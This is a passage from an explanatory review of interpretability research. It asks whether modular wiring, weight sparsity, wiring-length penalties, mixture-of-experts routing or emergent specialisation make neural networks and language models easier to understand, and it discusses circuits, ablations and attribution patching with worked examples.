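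The specialisation was also uneven and not very selective. In the third layer of the network with modular wiring, a single module was usually the most active for 86 of the 100 classes. In the second layer, disabling a module lowered accuracy by an average of 37 points on its own classes and 16 points on the others. Even these averages do not meet Salomone and colleagues' one-third rule for selectivity.

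Selecting one module per image gave a more even division that people could partly recognise. For example, some modules responded mainly to dogs or vehicles, and classes from the same broad category shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Unlike a penalty on weights, this method directly limits which neurons can process an image.

### Training pressures that produce stable pathways

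Building in separate experts and a router doesn't guarantee stable specialisation either. In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 82 short cognitive tasks, such as combining evidence from two stimuli. Each network had three layers, and each layer had a router and three experts: a recurrent network of 16 neurons, another of 32 neurons, and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged.

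The researchers looked for pathways, meaning combinations of experts that groups of tasks use reliably. They first scored how much each task relied on large experts by multiplying each expert's weight from the router by the square of its size. If a layer gives weights of 0.6 to the smaller network, 0.1 to the larger one and 0.3 to the skip connection, the score is 0.6 × 16² + 0.1 × 32² = 256. If tasks determine the pathways, a task with a high score in one trained network should also have a high score in another. They added three pressures in turn:

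| Training | Correlation of scores between networks |
|---|---|
| No added pressure | 0.03 |
| Cost for using larger experts | 0.15 |
| Lower cost while the network is still bad at a task | 0.71 |
| Random disabling of experts with low weights | 0.51 |

The third pressure made the pathways less consistent but much more self-sufficient. Without any added pressure, removing the experts that contributed 2.5% or less of a layer's output cut accuracy from 98% to 16%. The network depended heavily on experts that its routers gave almost no weight, so routing weights alone were a poor guide to what each expert did. With all three pressures, a similar test lowered accuracy from about 86% to between 74% and 78% (the paper gives two figures). However, the intact network was about 12 points less accurate than it was without the added pressures.

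The final networks also divided their work somewhat as the brain does. They used larger experts for harder tasks, and disabling the largest expert in each layer harmed hard tasks much more than easy ones. Cook and colleagues compare this with the brain's multiple-demand system, which is active during many kinds of difficult task. But the resemblance results partly from the training loss, which penalised the use of larger experts and reduced that penalty when the network was doing badly on a task. Dividing work by difficulty also doesn't imply that different experts store different concepts.

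### Could the tests have missed specialisation?

Golechha and colleagues suggest that their clusters may specialise at a level of detail they didn't test. The branches of InceptionV1 make this plausible. A branch that contains all of a layer's curve detectors is clearly specialised, but curves are useful for recognising wheels, eyes and cups. Disabling the branch would probably make the network slightly worse at recognising many classes, so a test based on classes could miss the branch's role. Hod and colleagues similarly found groups of neurons that responded to the same image but didn't specialise in classes.

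The number of clusters could matter too. Golechha and colleagues chose four arbitrarily, and if a task has ten natural parts, four clusters would have to combine some of them. Rossigneux and Haroun tried 4, 8 and 16 modules. With modular wiring, the most active module conveyed only 3–4% of the maximum possible information about class in each case, compared with 43–47% when the network selected one module per image. So the wrong number of clusters probably doesn't explain the low scores on this measure, though Rossigneux and Haroun didn't report ablations for 8 or 16 modules.

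Neither objection applies to Béna and Goodman's main experiment, which had two known subtasks and two modules. It is therefore the best evidence that modular wiring alone isn't enough to make the parts specialise, although the networks were tiny. Its main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they looked for specialisation only in the two modules they had built, so they could have missed a specialised part that was spread across both.

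Saha and colleagues show that disabling neurons can miss much of a network's specialisation. In one of their recurrent networks, they scored how well they could disable each of two tasks without harming the other. The score was 0 when they chose neurons by how strongly each task affected them, and only 0.08 when they searched for a better choice. It was 0.37 when they disabled directions of activity at right angles to one another, and 0.47 when the directions could be at other angles. The wiring experiments of Béna and Goodman, Golechha and colleagues, and Rossigneux and Haroun all disabled groups of neurons, so they could have missed functions that the networks had separated by direction of activity.

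## Do fewer or shorter connections make a network easier to interpret?

When Golechha and colleagues trained networks to have modular wiring, the circuits became smaller, but the clusters mostly did not become more specialised. The circuits may therefore have shrunk because of the pressure to use fewer connections, not because of the modules. Other researchers have tested this more directly by limiting the number or length of a network's connections without assigning its neurons to groups.

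### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They kept fewer as training went on, until the sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

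A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons. In the two-neuron example of superposition, reading out *boar* takes two weights, but it would take only one if a single neuron stood only for boars. A tight limit on weights should therefore discourage superposition.

To test this, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string in code with either a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every unit outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights inside it. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly hurt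 the model's performance on the task.

### How one circuit closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. (Nodes include neurons and the channels that carry information between layers.) It relies on one attention head, which works by matching. Each earlier token has a key and a value, the current token has a query, and the head copies values from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`:

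1. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, the attention head uses the first neuron's output as the key and the second neuron's output as the value.
3. The query at the end of the text is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

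People can easily recognise the concepts "a quotation has opened" and "it was a double mark". But Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand. They chose these because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

Another of the three gives better evidence that the explanations are right. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The researchers' explanation is that it estimates the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

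### The cost in capability and compute

Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but makes the model worse at predicting code. But when Gao and colleagues spread the same number of nonzero weights over a wider model, it predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes it as difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

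### Do the circuits match what the model does?

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, but pruning could produce circuits that the full model didn't use.

In one test, the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

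In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must usually have matched the first name. Many of the pruned circuits nearly always got these same-gender sentences wrong.

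Part of the problem is a step called layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so this step amplifies whatever remains, and a few units can then produce an effect that originally required many. When Drori prevented this amplification, the circuits became much larger.

Drori points out that these results don't count against sparse training itself. Drori also set disabled units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Even so, the 16-fold figure depends on a pruning method that can give misleading results. The prediction about long lists is more convincing, because the researchers checked it on the full model.

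### Removing weights after training

Counting edges has another problem, which is that a circuit can have far fewer edges but just as many neurons. If ten neurons feed ten others, a dense network has 100 edges between them, and a network with a tenth of the weights has about 10.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in an image classifier, a vision transformer that others had trained in the usual way. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, then trained it a little more to recover accuracy. Its wiring became more modular. The gap between its n-cut and that of shuffled copies rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed. The circuits for recognising each class contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes (15.8% of the total, compared with 15.0% in the original).

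The extra training explained part of that increase, since a dense model given the same training without pruning also had slightly larger circuits. Zhang's method of extracting circuits may explain some of the rest, because the pruned models lost more accuracy when random nodes were disabled. In any case, more modular wiring and far fewer weights did not make the decisions simpler.

This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, because Drori counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. Zhang suggests that a network trained with a limit on its weights can organise its computation around that limit, whereas removing weights after training leaves the old organisation in place. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the two methods on the same vision transformer.

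### Can a single weight be explained?

Circuits depend on a choice of task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided that choice by trying to explain one weight at a time across all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe what those places had in common. Each description took the form of a short program, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". They then applied two checks:

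- **Recovery:** restore the weight only where the description applies. This should undo most of the damage.
- **Inverse:** restore the weight only where the description doesn't apply. This should undo very little.

Suppose the model's prediction loss is 2.000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. If restoring it only where the description doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse is 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the description applies to no more than half of all tokens. The last condition rules out descriptions like "any token", which would otherwise pass with a perfect recovery score.

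The strictest version of the test required a description to work reliably on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these figures. The best comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The percentages cover only nonzero weights, and about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so for every 100 possible connections, the sparse model has about 1.8 unexplained weights and the dense one has 98.5.

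Most nonzero weights remained unexplained even in the sparse models. The successful descriptions specify when a weight matters but not what it does, and most only check for particular tokens. These results partly reflect a limitation of the test, because a short program can't easily express an idea such as "this refers to a person".

### Rewriting a dense model in sparse parts

Retraining would be unnecessary if researchers could find sparse parts in a model that already exists. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

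W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit that reads from 10 neurons and writes to 10 others has 20 edges but replaces 100 weights. The method searches for the A and B that best reproduce the layer's outputs on sample text, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices in the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2, errors accumulated and the prediction loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The rewriting used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse training, but the first figure excludes the text GPT-2 had already learned from.

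The two models had circuits of similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, disabling the sparse-trained model's circuits did little or no harm to its performance, so those circuits weren't necessary. The rewritten model's circuits were necessary on all four.

Yan and colleagues also rewrote single matrices in larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Their rewritten matrices needed fewer edges than a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate a layer using units that are rarely active. Counting edges favours their method because each transcoder unit connects to nearly every input and output, but they report needing fewer units too.

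There is much less evidence that people can recognise what the new units represent. Out of 9,208 units, the researchers examined six that were important for comparing numbers, and four of these responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text. The researchers also caution against assuming that every unit is independent or represents a single concept.

### Limiting activity instead of connections

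A network may not need fewer connections to be easier to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active rather than restricting the weights. Each layer of their small language model had 8,192 neurons in its feedforward part, and only the eight most active kept their activations for each token.

To test whether the neurons were nameable, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons and then used the description to decide which of 20 new examples would activate it. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. For a dense model with the same number of neurons, it was right only 66.7% of the time, so having more neurons doesn't alone explain the improvement.

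Gao and colleagues also mildly limited their models' activity, allowing about one activation in four to be nonzero, so their results don't come purely from having fewer weights. Arora and colleagues found compact circuits even among the ordinary neurons of dense language models, which had no such constraints.

### Penalising long connections

Shorter connections have a more direct link to modules. Clune and colleagues had already shown that a wiring cost makes evolved networks modular. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, brought the idea to ordinary training with a method called brain-inspired modular training. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and added a cost for long connections to the loss:

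loss = prediction error + λ Σ d|w|

Here w is a weight, d is the distance between the two neurons it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version also penalises biases. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4 adds 2 to the sum. Training can reduce this by shrinking the weight, but the weight may be useful, so the method also periodically tries swapping the positions of two neurons in the same layer. If a swap cuts the distance to 1, the weight adds only 0.5, and the network still computes the same function because each neuron keeps its connections.

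Liu and colleagues compared this method with a penalty that ignores distance. That penalty also removed many connections, but the remaining ones didn't form modules. With the full method, a network computing two unrelated formulas split into two halves, and another computing sums of squares developed one neuron for each squared input. Both networks formed recognisable parts, but as in the retina experiments, the researchers had chosen tasks that divide into those parts.

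The network trained on modular addition formed three branches that looked separate. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the network needed all three to do the task well. Liu and colleagues describe this as a kind of voting.

The loss in performance was often small. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, although the error on one formula rose about tenfold. The researchers mostly judged modularity by looking at drawings of the networks, in which thicker lines show larger weights. Weak connections are too thin to see, so the parts may look more separate than they are.

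### Finding the modules automatically

Soligo and colleagues built on this method in 2025 and replaced visual inspection with an algorithm. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to reach a goal on small grids while avoiding obstacles or choosing the right key.

Their algorithm groups neurons once by the weights between them and once by how closely their activity is correlated. It then merges neighbouring weight-based groups as long as this raises a combined score, which is higher when the groups are more isolated from one another and when the two groupings agree.

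The modules it found corresponded to directions of movement. In one network, disabling a module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In another, disabling a module reduced up and down moves by 95%. The separation was weaker when the penalty on long connections was smaller. In one such network, disabling the module for left and right reduced those moves by only 42%.

These are modules in the full sense, with separate wiring and separate jobs that people can name. But the networks received each object's position as separate coordinates, and each action moved along one axis, so the task was already divided the way the modules were. Making the networks modular also lowered their success rates by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle games, though by only 0.8% in the game with keys.

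On the video game Pong, the same training produced a single module, but the network had few enough connections to reveal that the player relied heavily on the opponent's position. This reliance made the player vulnerable to opponents that moved differently.

### What counted as interpretable

The studies used different standards, and some of them tested only whether there was less to examine:

| Study | What counted as interpretable | Who or what judged it |
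|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Few edges in each circuit | Pruning algorithm, plus researchers for three circuits |
| Zhang | Few nodes in each circuit, with little sharing | Pruning algorithm |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | A description predicts when a weight matters | Language model and ablation |
| Yan and colleagues | Few edges and units in each circuit | Ranking and ablation, plus researchers for six units |
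| Korznikov and colleagues | A description predicts when a neuron is active | Language model, plus researchers for 20 neurons |
| Liu and colleagues | Visible structure in a drawing of the network | Researchers |
| Soligo and colleagues | Modules that control a recognisable kind of action | Grouping algorithm and interventions |

The tests of written descriptions come closest to measuring nameable concepts, and sparse models did better than dense ones in both. None of these tests involved asking people who hadn't built the networks whether they understood them better, and none measured similarity alignment. A small circuit may be quicker to read, but Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

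### Are the circuits modules?

A circuit contains the parts of a network that a task needs, but a module must also work largely independently of the rest of the network. The circuit for quotation marks isn't clearly a module, because its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to unrelated things in other code.

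Circuits can also overlap heavily. In Zhang's original vision transformer, 2.7% of all nodes belonged to at least 90 of the 100 class circuits, about 14 times as many as expected by chance. Pruning did not reduce this shared core.

It can even be unclear whether two models have the same circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to write steps of logical proofs. When a fixed rule picked the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model, the circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one seemed to share many heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

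Sheng and Fu did find one group of components in the sparse model that behaved more like a module. These components belonged to the circuits for proofs that combined several rules, but not to the circuits for proofs that needed only one of those rules. Disabling them made the model worse at combining rules but largely preserved its ability to apply each rule alone.

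## Do networks without built-in modules develop a human-like division of labour?

Most of the networks described so far had features that encouraged modularity, such as separate groups of neurons, a penalty for long connections or a limit on weights. Ordinary language models have none of these. If they still divide their work roughly as the brain does, a modular architecture isn't necessary for a human-like division of labour.

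### Early evidence from small networks

Networks without built-in modules can specialise when they learn several tasks at once. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained one recurrent network on 20 simple tasks involving abilities such as working memory and decision-making. Under some training conditions, clusters of units specialised in different cognitive processes. A cluster need not correspond to a whole task. For example, a network that has learned to look towards a cue could reuse most of that skill to look away from it. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports this kind of reuse in later multitask networks.

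The brain has a separate system for recognising faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) compared this division of labour with that of an image classifier they had trained on faces and objects together. According to Miao (2025), who later retrained the same network, it had to recognise 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. The network separated the two tasks by itself. Its early stages stayed general and its final stages specialised, as in the brain, as MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* describes.

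To test whether a network would separate any two tasks, the researchers also trained networks on objects together with food or cars, for which the brain doesn't seem to have specialised regions. Dobs reported in a talk that these networks separated their tasks less. The degree of separation therefore depended on the task, in a way that roughly matched the brain.

### Searching for a language network

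Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a localiser, a test that identifies the regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to matched lists of non-words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to language models. They ran 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words through each model, then selected the 1% of units whose responses were most reliably stronger for the sentences.

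Disabling these units badly damaged the models' ability to use language. Given "The quick brown fox", the model Falcon-7b normally continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so with a random 1% of its units disabled. With the language units disabled, it produced "SomeSReadWhenISearchSome". Across ten models, disabling even the top 0.125% clearly lowered scores on language tests, whereas disabling the same number of random units had little effect.

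The results for reasoning were mixed. The researchers looked for units for demanding thought by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for units for reasoning about other minds by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Disabling the units for demanding thought had the expected effect on difficult maths problems in only three of ten models, and disabling the units for reasoning about other minds had the expected effect on questions about beliefs in four. The test could have missed some specialisation, because the models had at most 13 billion parameters and the researchers used only one benchmark for each kind of reasoning.

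Even the language units weren't selective. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without them can't understand its input, so it fails every task posed in words. But people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) raises another objection. Language models have a few outlier neurons whose activations are up to 20 times larger than those of others in the same layer, and even storing these values imprecisely ruins performance. If the localiser selected some of these neurons, setting them to zero would break the model whether or not they had anything to do with language. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 doesn't change the localiser's statistic, so the localiser doesn't favour units just for having large activations. But a few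 outliers among the selected units could still cause much of the loss in performance.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits instead. They chose five tasks about grammar and word meaning, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five that required reasoning or knowledge, such as giving a plausible end date for a war that began in 1842. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on each task. To test a set, they replaced the activity on every other connection with activity from a different version of the problem.

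The language circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another (median Jaccard index 0.15) than with the reasoning circuits (0.11). If the models had a single language network like the brain's, the language circuits should have overlapped heavily with one another and very little with the rest. Every circuit included all the feedforward layers, but these shared layers don't explain the small difference, since leaving them out lowered the median across all pairs only from 0.11 to 0.10.

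The researchers found a clearer separation between language and reasoning when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. On their scale, 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance when every connection carries activity from the wrong problem. The median score was 0.11 for a language circuit on another language task and 0.14 for a reasoning circuit on another reasoning task. When a circuit from one category ran a task from the other, the medians were only 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the direction. All of these scores are low, so a circuit for one task could do very little of another, but the language tasks still formed their own cluster when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could do them best.

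Grammar tasks may overlap more than these circuits suggest. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a localiser to find the units most responsive to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They found that different types of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, relied on the same units.

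### How attribution patching finds a task's neurons

Hanna and colleagues put all reasoning and knowledge into one category, but the brain has separate networks for formal, physical and social reasoning. Han and colleagues tested for this finer division in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks consist of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in a detail that changes the answer:

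| Domain | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The keys on the table (*are*) | The key on the table (*is*) |
| Formal reasoning | 132 − 129 = (*3*) | 130 − 129 = (*1*) |
| Physical reasoning | A flashlight pointed at rough charcoal (*absorbs*) | A flashlight pointed at a shiny steel blade (*reflects*) |
| Social reasoning | Ali just won the competition (*joyful*) | Ali just lost the competition (*sad*) |

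Testing each neuron by ablation would take over a million runs per problem. Attribution patching estimates the result for every neuron at once:

1. Run both versions through the model and record each neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
2. Compute each neuron's gradient, which is how fast the model's preference for the right answer grows as the neuron's activation increases.
3. Multiply the difference in activation by the gradient.
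4. Add up the results over all of the task's pairs, and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals.

In symbols, the score for neuron i on one pair is:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × gradientᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation. Suppose three neurons give these values for "keys" and "key":

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
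|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neuron 2 detects the plural but doesn't affect the choice of verb. Neuron 3 affects the choice but responds equally to both nouns. Only neuron 1 uses the plural to choose the verb, so only it gets a score.

The method assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, which is only approximately true, so Han and colleagues checked the method with real ablations. They took the top neurons for one task, such as addition. Then they ran the model on another task, such as multiplication, but gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative multiplication problem. If multiplication depends on the same neurons as addition, the model should make more mistakes.

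### Four groups of tasks

Across the six models, the lists of top neurons for two tasks had an average Jaccard index of 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Both differences appeared in every model.

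| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

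The researchers also clustered the tasks by their overlaps, without using the domain labels. The resulting groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers set the number of groups to four, so this is evidence about which tasks belong together but not about how many groups there are.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. The neurons for different social tasks overlapped significantly more with each other than with those for other domains' tasks, but the difference in ablation effects wasn't statistically significant. Ablating the neurons for other domains' tasks lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as ablating the social neurons did.

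The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairings of one task's neurons with another task. Counting the four domains equally would reduce the average loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points. Eight of the formal tasks are also closely related calculations with two or three numbers, written in digits or in words, so it would be surprising if they didn't share neurons.

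The 12.9% overlap between tasks in the same domain means that two lists of equal length share about 23% of their neurons. Two random lists of this length would have an overlap of only about 0.05%, so even the 3.0% overlap between domains is about 60 times what chance would produce. But more than three-quarters of the top neurons for a task are not on the list for a typical task in the same domain, whereas the brain's language network responds to grammar and word meaning in much the same way. The models' domains are better described as loose families of tasks, where each task has many neurons of its own.

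### Did the choice of tasks create the groups?

Han and colleagues chose tasks to fit four domains that neuroscientists had already described, so some grouping was likely. Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, since physical problems mention materials and social problems mention feelings. To test whether this was enough to produce the groups, the researchers repeated the clustering using four measures of how similar the prompts were. The best measure, which used a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the score for neurons. Two tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This effect was much smaller when the researchers controlled for sentence meaning than when they controlled for the other three measures, so meaning probably accounts for part of the grouping.

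Prompt layout could also matter. Seven of the nine physical tasks show two solved examples and then a third case to label. A neuron that signalled "same answer as the first example" would help with all seven without representing any physics. Three social tasks use the same layout. If these three shared more neurons with the physical tasks than the other social tasks did, layout would be part of the explanation.

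The much smaller GPT-2 (124 million parameters) provided another check. It did well on the language tasks but far worse than chance on the reasoning tasks, mostly because it preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but little grouping remained when the researchers left out the language tasks. The tasks and the method therefore don't produce four groups in every model. But the missing groups could be due to GPT-2's small size rather than its poor reasoning. Attribution patching also has little to measure if a model barely distinguishes the two versions of a problem. An early training snapshot of one of the six large models would be a better comparison.

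The most convincing evidence that the groups are human-like is that arithmetic and computer code, which look very different but rely on the same brain network, shared substantially more artificial neurons than arithmetic and physical reasoning did. However, Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been directly tested against brain activity, so they assigned those tasks to brain networks by hypothesis. The human division of labour is also disputed. Hanna and colleagues note that some neuroscientists question whether grammar can be separated from other uses of language.

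### Are the groups modules?

None of the six models had built-in experts, so the grouping must have developed during training.

But this is evidence of functional specialisation, not structural modularity, because Han and colleagues measured which neurons matter for a task, not how they are connected. The top neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons are also common in early layers. The ablations also don't show whether a domain's neurons could do its tasks alone. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits scored low on each other's tasks, which suggests that the neurons shared by a whole domain might not be enough.

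The size of the ablation effect depends on the method. Giving a neuron its activation from the alternative problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while replacing the activation with its average doesn't. When the researchers used averages in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within the domain fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 points for physical reasoning. The loss in other domains was 0.6 points in both cases. The neurons were still selective, but the model could mostly do without them, perhaps because of the kind of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found.

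This check also addresses a possible objection to the language result. The two versions of an arithmetic problem have the same grammar, so grammar neurons would have almost the same activations on both, and swapping those activations could hardly do any harm. But when average values were used instead, ablating the language neurons still reduced performance by only 0.6 points in other domains, compared with 6.2 points on language tasks.

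Two differences in method may explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model without its language units couldn't do anything. They disabled ten times as large a share of units as Han and colleagues did, and they chose units that respond to sentences in general. Han and colleagues chose neurons that help to select the right word at the last token before the answer. Much of the processing needed to understand a problem happens at earlier tokens, so these "language neurons" may handle the choice of grammatical forms but not comprehension.

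The separation is also clearest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, a ratio of 1.4. Hanna and colleagues' medians of 0.15 and 0.11 have about the same ratio, so the two studies may be compatible. A circuit that preserves 85% of a model's performance has to include many general-purpose components, most of which a short list of the most important neurons leaves out.

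In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% of neurons for a domain lowered accuracy by 43 points in that domain and about 17 points in others. Removing enough neurons to disable one kind of reasoning would therefore also damage the others. Han and colleagues give a more encouraging example, though it is limited to a single question, in which the same model explained how heat ages a rubber band. When 5% of its neurons were set to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right if these were language neurons, and wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong if they were physical reasoning neurons.

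### Is a modular architecture necessary?

These results weaken one argument for building modules into language models. As Hanna and colleagues explain, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) suggested that models might reason better if they separated language from other abilities as the brain does, whether by design or through training. Han and colleagues' models developed a partial separation through training alone. The models don't need to save energy as the brain does, so that pressure isn't necessary for a partial separation to develop.

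The cause of the separation is less clear. Han and colleagues suggest that it arises because a model has to keep different computations from interfering with one another, both while it processes a text and while it learns. A detective novel, for example, may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives all at once. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The separation could also come from the training text, in which computer code and descriptions of people's feelings mostly appear in different places.

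These studies also don't show that the separation makes models more capable. Hanna and colleagues point out that if models already separate language from reasoning and still reason poorly, separation isn't enough for good performance.

Built-in modules could still make the division sharper or easier to control, and some researchers have tried this by assigning experts to particular brain networks. Even if a modular model divides its work as people do, researchers would have to compare it with a dense model of similar ability, trained on the same text and tested on the same tasks, to show that the architecture was responsible.

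## Are mixture-of-experts models easier to interpret than dense ones?

Dense language models develop a partial division of labour without built-in experts, so adding experts would have to do more than divide the labour to make a model easier to interpret. It may also reduce the number of concepts each neuron has to represent, because the router sends each expert only some of the inputs.

### Experts in a toy network

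Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by adding experts to Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. Each network had to compress 100 artificial concepts into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense network used all 20 dimensions for every input, while the others divided them among experts:

| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts active per input |
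|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 |

The researchers measured superposition in features per dimension. For a dense network, this score is the sum of the squared lengths of the concepts' arrows, divided by the number of dimensions. The arrows for *lipstick*, *boar* and *clock* in the first section's example each have a length of 1 and share two dimensions, so the score is 3/2. A score above 1 means some concepts overlap.

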